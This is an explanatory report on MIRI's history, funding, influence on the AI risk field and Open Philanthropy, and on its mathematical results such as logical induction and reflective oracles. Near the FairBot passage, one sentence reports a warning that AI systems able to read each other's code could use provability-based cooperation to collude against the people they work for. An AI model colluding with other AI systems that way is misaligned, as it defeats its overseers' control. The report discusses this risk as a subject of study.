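# MIRI's influence on the AI risk field and on AI companies, weighed apart from its research

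## What MIRI is and what there is to credit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger from AI smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it was among the first organisations to take up the subject. It has published mathematics and essays, run conferences, helped to start other organisations and, most recently, pressed governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. Many people who think little of the mathematics still credit MIRI with naming the problem early, drawing people to it, and changing the minds of funders and of some people who later founded AI companies. Others accept most of that story but conclude that the same influence sped up the technology MIRI was warning about.

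*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which AI must be able to do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to handling a social situation deftly. *Capabilities* are what AI systems can do, and the word also covers the work of making them do more. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In its early years MIRI used the term "Friendly AI" instead, meaning a very powerful AI with humane and stable goals. *Field-building* is work that brings people, money and institutions to a problem, as opposed to work on the problem itself. *Agenda-setting* is influence over which questions a field treats as important and what words it uses for them, and a mathematician can do it by posing a good problem without ever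 solving it.

### From building AI to warning about it

MIRI's founders originally called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and they intended to build an AI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose they gave on its tax forms until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky wanted to do this quickly because he assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be more moral. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to think that a superintelligence need not follow human morality, and the institute turned to working out how to make one safe. Its early engineering produced little. It began developing Flare, a programming language for AI work, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

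The institute's audience grew. In 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that winter the investor Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. In 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford. The summit became a yearly conference on the future of AI and related technologies. Over the next three years Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a very long series of essays on reasoning and AI, and in 2009 the institute launched LessWrong, the online forum that grew out of them. That year the institute also began bringing in students and other visitors as fellows.

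All this came from a very small group. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. Karnofsky (2011) lists four full-time employees, on salaries from $36,000 to $80,000, and expenses of about $500,000 a year. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, which over a full year would be more than a third of those expenses. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 raised over the previous year. The staff sorted their activities under headings that included theory, getting published for prestige, and "evangelism". In *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor who went through the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 had expected many small donors but found that the institute depended heavily on a few rich ones. In 2007, three people gave $323,000 between them.

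MIRI sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, in December 2012 and took its present name the next month. It had already spun out its training in reasoning as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops. MIRI (2013) described the result as going from three activities to one, research. It said it cut public outreach because more of it might not be worth much, and because university groups at Oxford and Cambridge had started doing it with a prestige that MIRI could not match. It still planned more indirect outreach for 2014 (*2013 in Review*). Its research then went mostly into *agent foundations*, the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making agents. In 2017 MIRI turned to more engineering-heavy work, and by the end of 2020 its leaders had lost most of their hope in that.

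MIRI (2025) reported that it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, with the peak in 2020, when its team was largest. Thiel's foundation is still among the biggest donors in its history, but MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now lists it alongside several cryptocurrency investors and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving.

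In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025* shows research spending falling from $3.25 million in 2024 to $1.76 million in 2025, while outreach spending rose from $1.76 million to $3.80 million, out of a total of $7.66 million. These figures probably understate the change, because MIRI has said that its 2026 budget counts governance work, such as drafting an international agreement, mostly as research. A note in the same report still describes MIRI as studying "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior". About seven people, including Yudkowsky, worked full-time on communications at the end of 2025. By October 2026 MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was calling on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts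 Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026).

Donors have backed the new course. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million, short of its $6 million target but still its best ever. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together the gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

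MIRI has given different accounts of its history. In its 2025 appeal to donors, it said its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research. Ten years earlier, in *Assessing our past and potential impact*, it said it had turned in recent years from an organisation "that primarily worked on movement growth", through the Summits and the writing on rationality, to one that did only technical research. The older account is more credible because it was written closer to the events and fits the activities that staff described to Karnofsky in 2011. Open Philanthropy also concluded, when it looked into MIRI in 2016, that the institute had for several years mainly articulated and communicated problems of AI safety. This matters for credit because, if the first dozen years were mostly persuasion, MIRI was trying to produce the influence people now attribute to it, rather than gaining it as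 an accidental by-product of research that fell short.

### Who could hold the credit

When people say that "MIRI" got them worried about AI, they may mean the institute, Yudkowsky's essays, a forum, a workshop, or a book by someone at Oxford. These overlap, so adding up their achievements carelessly will count some twice.

Yudkowsky's writing is the hardest thing to separate from the institute. He was already writing about superhuman AI before the institute existed, with the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996 and the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design document, in 1998. The tax filings in *SIAI* show that the institute supported him with research grants from 2002 to 2005 and a salary from 2006, so he was on its payroll when he wrote the Sequences. Without an employer of this kind, he would probably still have written, but less.

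Credit for LessWrong is similarly hard to assign. The institute founded it and Yudkowsky's essays attracted its first readers, but much of a forum's value comes from unpaid contributors. CFAR began inside the institute and then became a separate organisation. Even so, MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) named CFAR, along with the Summit, as the main way the institute had met its outreach and education goals the previous year. Giving MIRI full credit for those goals and then counting CFAR separately would count the same workshops twice.

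MIRI also had allies, four of whom were its advisers by 2015. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the best-known academic case for worrying about AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist, helped to start the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which funds and publicises work on such risks. Stuart Russell co-wrote the leading AI textbook. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, co-founded both FLI and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and cited MIRI as a key source for his views on AI. Ideas moved in both directions between these groups. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013) that Bostrom's forthcoming book organised much of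 the research that MIRI, FHI and others had done. He also thanked Bostrom for giving the subject a shared language, because without one people often spent the first hour of a conversation working out what the other person meant.

The dates limit how much credit MIRI can claim directly. By MIRI's own account in mid-2015, the scenario it worried about had risen to national attention only in the previous six to twelve months, about two years after it had cut back on outreach. If MIRI deserves a large share of the credit for that attention, it is because its earlier work reached people like Bostrom and Tallinn, who then made the case publicly. This is plausible, but that influence would be indirect, and each step would also have depended on other people's work.

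### What MIRI claimed in 2015

MIRI wrote the 2015 assessment to answer donors' questions during a fundraiser. One donor, a trader named Maxwell Fritz, had written that AI seemed a real concern but that he had "no idea whether MIRI are the right people to work on it". In reply, MIRI sorted its most important accomplishments into three categories: writing up the top-priority problems in alignment, beginning early work on them, and getting people interested in its research and mission.

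MIRI could point to seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014 as evidence for its research, though it openly admitted that it had published many of its results itself. It said that reviewers had more than once rejected a paper because they found the results interesting but the AI motivation too strange. It also said that donors who wanted a detailed independent verdict should wait, probably a year or two, for academics to respond.

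Its evidence of influence was more developed. The 2009 edition of Russell's textbook, written with Peter Norvig, cited Yudkowsky's ideas prominently, and so did *Superintelligence*. The textbook citation is stronger evidence, since it came years before the subject was respectable and from outside the small circle of institutes. MIRI also pointed to an early 2014 article in which Russell, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek named it as one of four small nonprofits doing serious research on long-term AI risk. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of its four authors were MIRI advisers by the time MIRI quoted them. MIRI claimed only a share of the credit for the recent success in popularising the field, and named Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and Tallinn as others who had earned it.

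The first of the three categories is hard to classify as either research or influence. A written-up problem is research that a mathematician can judge, but it is also an effort to set the agenda, and it can succeed at that even if MIRI's own attempts at a solution fail.

How much a group this size could influence the field depended on how few others worked in it. MIRI (2014) estimated that perhaps fewer than five people in the world worked explicitly and full-time on Friendly AI research. The number is low partly because "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term, and a researcher outside MIRI's circle was unlikely to describe their job that way.

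### Why weigh the influence separately, and why its sign is in dispute

Karnofsky's position in 2011 shows how the two judgments can come apart. He told the institute's staff that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI would threaten humanity's existence. He also told them that, as far as he could judge, the specific work they were doing would not help. Somebody who holds both opinions will give the research a low mark and may still think it valuable that an organisation was out making the argument. (The notes do not establish that Karnofsky got his views from the institute, which is the sort of gap that turns up whenever one tries to trace influence.)

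MIRI never separated its research from its influence so neatly. In 2013 it justified its focus on mathematics partly by saying that a mathematician might take up a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Open Philanthropy's record of a discussion that October, someone suggested to Yudkowsky that the research had a dual goal, to be useful in itself and to attract the right community of people. "I guess so," he answered. He had never had much hope of making a random AGI project safe by handing it a set of results. He thought a project would have to care about safety from the start, so it mattered a great deal who was in it.

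The dispute over whether MIRI's influence has been good or bad also begins there. In the 2011 interview, the staff said they were wary of patents and commercial products because spreading knowledge useful for building AGI could work directly against their mission. Earlier in the same conversation, they had cited as a small sign of outside validation that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of the community and might soon hire another. These positions are consistent only if a safety-minded person on such a team does more to make its work safer than to speed it up. Much of the later argument over MIRI's influence is about whether that is true. Critics use *acceleration* to mean bringing powerful AI about earlier than it would otherwise have come. An organisation that persuades talented people that AGI is possible and will matter more than anything else may cause some acceleration, whatever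 its intentions.

MIRI's own ambitions complicate this further. The mission statement it adopted in early 2013 still included, "as necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane goals. The wording was a compromise between Muehlhauser, who hoped MIRI would never need to try, and Yudkowsky, who was more confident that MIRI, or something like it, should. Wei Dai, who argued with Yudkowsky about it at the time, maintains in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI was bad even then, before anyone knew how hard alignment would be.

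People who ran the institute also disagree about whether its influence has been good or bad. Michael Vassar, its president from 2009 to 2012, told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*, that the people now trying to pause AI are "bad people", although he puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 in the tens of percent. A critic like Vassar would count MIRI's recent campaigning against it. Someone who fears acceleration might see the campaigning as the best thing MIRI has done, and the harm as coming from the years when it made AGI sound important to ambitious people in Silicon Valley. Weighing that influence means asking how much of what those people did would have happened without MIRI, and whether the rest was for the better.

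## The technical results and what became of them

From 2013 MIRI put most of its effort into mathematics. That work produced several theorems, and a few researchers elsewhere are still building on them. MIRI wanted a theory good enough to guide the people who would build very powerful AI, but the work did not produce one.

### Why MIRI started with ideal agents

In a 2016 appeal to donors, MIRI described the smarter-than-human AI systems that people could align as a small target in an enormous space of possible designs. MIRI doubted that anyone would hit the target without a fairly principled understanding of how their systems reasoned, and it did not think the machine learning of the time offered one. It therefore looked for the biggest gaps in the theory of reasoning and planning, and hoped that filling them would steer later engineers towards designs they could understand. It also avoided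 problems that universities and companies were well placed to solve. That rule is sensible for a small charity, but it makes others less likely to use the results, because few people are waiting for the solution to a problem that nobody else would have worked on.

AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000, was the natural ideal to start from. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, favours the simple ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but MIRI was more troubled that AIXI is not part of the world it predicts. A real AI is a machine inside the world, so it has to reason about itself, about other agents who are reasoning about it, and about mathematics it has not had time to work out. If nobody could say what good reasoning would be for such an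 agent even with unlimited computing power, it would be hard to tell whether a practical system was getting close. In 2015 MIRI set itself the "very ambitious" benchmark of a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020", meaning a theory of an ideal agent that is part of its own world.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about things one has not observed, but it fails for things one could work out and has not. For example, a person may be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. Under the rules of probability, one must then be at least as confident in the claim about π as in 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who follows the rules perfectly can therefore never be unsure about arithmetic, though real reasoners often are.

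*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard that a limited reasoner can meet. All five authors were at MIRI. They imagine the reasoner running a stock market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence, and that price is the probability it assigns to the sentence, so 75 cents for Goldbach's conjecture means 75% confidence. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover publishes theorems as it proves them. In the standard example, by day *n* it has published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most *n* characters.

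Traders then look for mistakes in the prices. A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day, which converts the price history, including that day's prices, into orders to buy and sell. The program must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to produce the strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

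On any given day, a trader's shares and cash have a value under each way of labelling the sentences true or false that the published proofs have not yet ruled out. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, across all days, never drop below some fixed floor but rise without limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a *logical inductor*.

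Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and never changes the price, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem-prover publishes a proof on day 10, the trader has spent five dollars by then, the most it could have lost. From that day on, every share is certainly worth a dollar. The trader is 50 dollars ahead after 100 days and 500 dollars ahead after 1,000, and its profit keeps growing without limit, so the market fails the criterion. A fixed price of 99 cents would fail too, because the trader would still make a cent a day, so the price has to go to a dollar.

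A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Say the theorem-prover will publish "A or B", although nobody can prove either one separately. If a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30, the trader can buy both for 50 cents, and the pair will be worth at least a dollar.

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists. The proof combines the traders into one giant trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the giant trader has no profitable trade left. Such prices are guaranteed to exist because the traders' strategies are continuous. For example, a sentence might amount to "my price today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy whenever the price was under 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance the market. Continuous strategies avoid this paradox because there is always a price between buying and selling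 at which the traders do neither.

This one criterion implies that prices converge to fully consistent probabilities as time goes to infinity. More usefully, it implies that prices can become accurate before proofs are found. If a program can quickly generate an endless list of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches a dollar as *n* grows, even when the proofs take vastly longer to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. And if the digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a far-off digit is a 7, as a sensible person would.

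Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It runs extremely slowly, with no computable bound on how long one must wait for good prices, and it has no way of selecting which questions to work on. They hoped it would play the role that Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, an uncomputable ideal, plays for statistics. The theory's basic idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complicated ones is now common in that field. The recent uses of logical induction described below are still theoretical.

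### Oracles, decisions and "Embedded Agency"

*Reflective oracles* are used to model agents who predict each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both players are ordinary computer programs that can read each other's code, neither can predict the other, because each would have to simulate an opponent that is simulating it, and the simulation would never end. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives the programs access to an imaginary device, the oracle, that takes a program and a probability *p* and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability above or below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. This avoids a contradiction when a program queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite, because the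 oracle can answer at random and the program outputs 1 half the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues then proved that agents who use such an oracle to maximise their expected reward will play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing theirs alone. In this setting the players are just parts of the world, whereas classical game theory has to list them as special objects.

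*Functional decision theory* is an attempt to say what such an agent should do. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) starts with two perfect psychological twins in separate rooms, who must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Someone who follows *causal decision theory* considers only what their own act causes, and so reasons that defecting is worth an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. If both twins reason this way, each leaves with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend asking instead which output of one's own line of reasoning would be best. Twins who do this both cooperate, because they are running the same reasoning.

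The older rival, *evidential decision theory*, also leads to cooperation here, because its followers pick the act they would be happiest to learn they had done. The two older theories give different answers in two standard puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected you to leave behind a second box holding $1,000. People who take only the closed box can expect about $990,000, and people who take both about $11,000, yet causal decision theorists take both because the money is already there or not. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theorists give up smoking, even though this doesn't lower their risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the answer that leaves people better off in both cases. They treat the predictor's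 forecast as changing with your choice because it depends on a model of your reasoning, but the lesion contains no such model, so it gives you no reason to quit smoking.

It is hard to say what would happen if a decision procedure gave a different output, because the procedure is a fixed mathematical function. The question is a bit like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good theory of reasoning should, among other things, give sensible answers to impossible suppositions, but they do not claim that logical induction does so.

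"Embedded Agency" brought these lines of work together. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both at MIRI, published it in 2018 as a series of illustrated posts and later as a paper. It mostly describes open problems. An agent inside the world has to make decisions while being part of what it is deciding about, model a world bigger than itself, build successors it can trust, and keep its own parts from working against each other. The paper's achievement was to present these problems as aspects of one question about what it means to be an agent. It also gave other people something short to cite.

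### The private programme

That work was public, but most of the engineering-heavy research that MIRI began in 2017 was not. In November 2018 Soares, then its executive director, announced that new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", staying inside MIRI unless someone made a case for releasing it. One reason was the fear that a better understanding of AI would help people build it sooner. Another was that researchers might think more freely if they did not have to justify every step to outsiders.

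In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was not referring to logical induction or reflective oracles. His statement is believable, since a charity gains little by telling donors that three years of research had mostly failed. But outsiders cannot examine what MIRI tried or why it failed, so they cannot learn to avoid the same mistakes, and they have almost no basis for giving MIRI credit for the private research.

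MIRI continued to support agent foundations research on a smaller scale. By January 2024 its leaders thought it very unlikely that the alignment field, including MIRI, would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Soares and Yudkowsky also thought that humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first look for ways to make people smarter. One colleague disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI was comparatively good at and that its agent foundations experience could help produce frameworks for regulating AI.

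MIRI parted with its agent foundations team later that year. Other researchers had already left. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, moved to the University of California, Berkeley, and worked with Stuart Russell on open problems about programs that can read each other's code. Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction* and *Reflective Oracles*, is now at Median Group, a small research organisation.

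### Who has built on the results

Reflective oracles have the best record, partly because they helped solve a problem that people outside MIRI already had. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who learn from experience will learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability to what the others actually do. It is hard to find a rich set of strategies that also contains the best responses to opponents drawn from that set. For two decades the main results on this "grain of truth" problem were proofs that various approaches could not work. Jan Leike, Taylor and Benja Fallenstein announced a solution based on reflective oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016).

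That solution did not fully state or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original question, according to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), who supply one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their set includes every computable strategy, and learning players who use it in a known repeated game end up arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. Somebody else might have found this without MIRI, but the problem had been open for more than twenty years, which is better evidence of a real contribution than exists for most of MIRI's work.

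The clearest use of MIRI's results by outsiders is a 2025 paper from Google, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues. They want AI agents that can deal with other learning agents, and they think the usual theory fails because it treats the agent as separate from its world. They cite Demski and Garrabrant for the alternative and call reflective oracles a "landmark mathematical construction". Their ideal agent starts with beliefs about whole universes that contain it, and predicts its own actions along with everything else. This is probably the nearest anyone has come to MIRI's naturalised AIXI, though it arrived five years after MIRI's target date. Twelve of the thirteen authors list Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team as an affiliation, and the other is Hutter.

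Research fellows are using the oracles as well. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) asks whether an ideal predictor can predict as well as a rival that captures only part of a pattern. For example, if every second bit in a string copies the one before it and the rest follow no rule, the standard version of Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn the copying rule, although a modified version succeeds. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns such partial patterns too, and extends the result to cases where the rival has only a range of probabilities.

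These three projects are less independent than they look. Hutter co-wrote both 2025 papers, Taylor co-wrote the one on the grain of truth, and that paper's lead author, Cole Wyeth, was one of Kusum's mentors. It would be fairer to say that MIRI made a lasting contribution to one small research tradition, the one around AIXI, which has recently attracted a team at Google.

Functional decision theory has had a cooler reception in recent work. Meulemans and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, want their agents to cooperate with their twins, but they use evidential decision theory and defend it as rational for agents that are part of their world. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls functional decision theory "an interesting alternative" but also challenges it. People who take one box often ask those who take both why they aren't rich if they're so rational. The paper describes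 a realistic version of Newcomb's problem in which, it argues, this question would count against functional decision theory just as much as against causal decision theory. The objection is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares because they rely heavily on the claim that their agents end up richer.

Logical induction is harder to assess. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, work on almost the same question. They prove that no computable function can assign probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic while giving every theorem probability 1 and obeying the usual addition rule. At best, a computer can approach such a function in the limit, with no way to tell how close it is, which they call "wholly unsatisfying". They say they do not yet know what a computable function that learns from logic would look like, and suggest looking for a middle ground.

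A logical inductor is a middle ground of that kind. Its prices can be computed every day but obey the rules of probability only in the limit. It might not satisfy Mercier and colleagues, since nobody can compute how quickly the prices improve, but one would expect them to discuss it. The three specialists were writing on this subject ten years after *Logical Induction* was published, yet they neither cite the paper nor mention its theorem, which is MIRI's best known. One omission proves little about the paper's reception.

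*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that tries to recruit mathematicians with no background in the field, presents logical induction as one answer to how a program should estimate what another program will do before it can prove anything. Levine gives more space to an older theorem by Yudkowsky and five co-authors about FairBot, a program that cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, which says that if arithmetic can prove that a particular sentence is true if provable, then it can prove the sentence itself. Other researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer in the proof language Lean 4. Levine also warns that AI systems able to read each other's code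 might use the same method to collude against the people they work for.

### Whether posing problems counts

In 2016 MIRI said that most of its work aimed at "seeding the field with ideas", which is a defence against the complaint that it proved few theorems. In a field that has hardly formed, finding the right question can be most of the task. Garrabrant and colleagues' paper on uncertainty about logic is a good example of turning a vague worry into mathematics. They complained that it was not clear what would count as a satisfactory account of such uncertainty. They collected 17 properties that people had asked for, and showed that a computable market meeting their one criterion has ten more of them.

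The defence does not cover everything, though. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the worry about logical uncertainty back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Newcomb's problem was first published in 1969, and the grain of truth problem dates from 1993. MIRI deserves credit for its answers to these problems, but it did not pose them. "Embedded Agency" fits the defence better, and the Google paper is evidence that its framing has spread.

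MIRI's more demanding aim was for the developers of the first general reasoning machines to choose from designs that were easier to understand than those of 2016. This has not happened. Levine writes in 2026 that current training methods produce systems whose thinking their engineers often cannot follow.

A commenter on the 2016 appeal objected that outsiders could hardly check whether the seeding was working, because few donors can judge technical computer science. Open Philanthropy had asked experts to judge the research, and MIRI's response seemed to the commenter to imply that even experts would miss its value without a long exchange with MIRI. The commenter doubted that the gap in understanding was so wide, and noted that the excited blog posts about logical induction came from people already close to MIRI. A MIRI staff member replied that working outside universities allowed it to pursue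 results that were useful in themselves but unlikely to impress academics. That may well be true, but it also means that academic indifference could never count against the research. As a test, the commenter bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of the research would not be more favourable than its first, but lost the bet.

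## How Open Philanthropy judged the research and funded MIRI anyway

Between 2016 and 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended about $14.6 million in general support for MIRI. It made the first of these grants just after a long review in which it judged MIRI's research weak. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy in 2016, had been discussing MIRI with its supporters since 2007, and for much of that time he thought it a poor place to donate. He and his colleagues recorded their reasons as they went, so readers can trace how MIRI influenced one of the field's largest funders.

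### Karnofsky's case against the institute

Karnofsky took the subject seriously from early on, writing for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame many people laughed off discussion of them. He did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors, but said he would attend that year's Singularity Summit to learn more.

Karnofsky gave his full reasons two years later in a post on LessWrong (Karnofsky 2012). He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built an extremely powerful AI with a goal it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the AI on. The institute itself argued that a small error in the goal would be fatal, and he thought complicated plans usually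 fail when nobody can test them along the way.

Karnofsky also thought the institute was preparing for the wrong kind of AI. He called software like Google Maps a "tool" because it scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the decision to the driver. An "agent" would work out the same route and then drive it. He argued that nearly all software worked as a tool and that an advanced AI could too. A tool AI would be much safer, he thought, and it could help people work out how to build a safe agent later. In his view, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by assuming that advanced AI would be an agent.

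His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. He argued that less advanced AI might change the world so much that any theory of Friendliness written beforehand would be useless. He saw a greater than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove more or less irrelevant. So he expected the work to have no effect, and thought any effect it did have would make human extinction more likely.

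The organisation did not impress Karnofsky either. It claimed unusual insight into rationality but had few achievements to show for it. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, someone stole $118,803 from it. Its best-known backers, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, seemed from their talks to disagree with its main views. It did have some expert support. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, Google's lead AGI developer, as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. Karnofsky concluded that donors would probably help the institute's mission more by withholding their money.

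People at the institute conceded much of this. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Luke Muehlhauser recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he became executive director. Most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

Yudkowsky conceded less about tools. He accepted that they might be somewhat safer, but argued that intending to use a very powerful AI as a tool does not make its mathematics much easier to get right. A systems administrator in the same thread said they often wrote a program to answer a question and then, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's argument, because even if tools are safer, people have an everyday reason to turn them into agents.

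### Why he changed his mind

Karnofsky announced his reversal in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* on 6 September 2016, the same day that MIRI announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy. The full explanation is in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that a topic this important must have experts, and that if they did not endorse MIRI's arguments, they probably had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to give.

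Karnofsky began to doubt this in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in the risks MIRI talked about, or worried about looking unserious, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing those risks. Before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published in 2014, Karnofsky skimmed it and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. But Stuart Russell agreed that there was an alignment problem, and Karnofsky found the criticisms he saw weak. None of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

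He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He now thought it might make agents easier to build than tools, which had seemed unlikely to him in 2012.

When Open Philanthropy judged MIRI in 2016, it was working on AI risk partly because of MIRI. Karnofsky first heard about the alignment problem in 2007, from people who introduced him to Yudkowsky's views. The people who pressed the case on him in those years included Michael Vassar, later MIRI's president, and Carl Shulman, whose reasoning he came to admire. Open Philanthropy wrote that its informal conversations with MIRI over the years had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually to make it a focus area.

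However, MIRI's arguments had failed to persuade Karnofsky between 2007 and 2012, and its lack of expert support may even have delayed him, since he took it as a sign that the whole concern was mistaken. Bostrom succeeded with much the same message, and his book drew on MIRI's work. Without MIRI, Karnofsky would probably still have come across the argument, but later and in a less developed form. It is hard to say whether that would have delayed Open Philanthropy by one year or many.

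The people who ran the review also had ties to MIRI and its allies. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation of the grant, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of mind. Paul Christiano, one of the technical advisers, had spent part of 2013 developing mathematics that came out of a MIRI workshop, according to Open Philanthropy (2013). He had also co-written *Reflective Oracles*. These ties would tend to make the reviewers kinder, so their harsh verdict on the research is more believable, but their praise of MIRI's wider influence is less independent than a stranger's would be.

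### What the reviewers found

The review covered four papers and one unpublished result from the previous 18 months, all in agent foundations. Four of the five dealt with how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove, and the unpublished one was an early version of logical induction. The selection leaned towards work by newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much an additional researcher would contribute.

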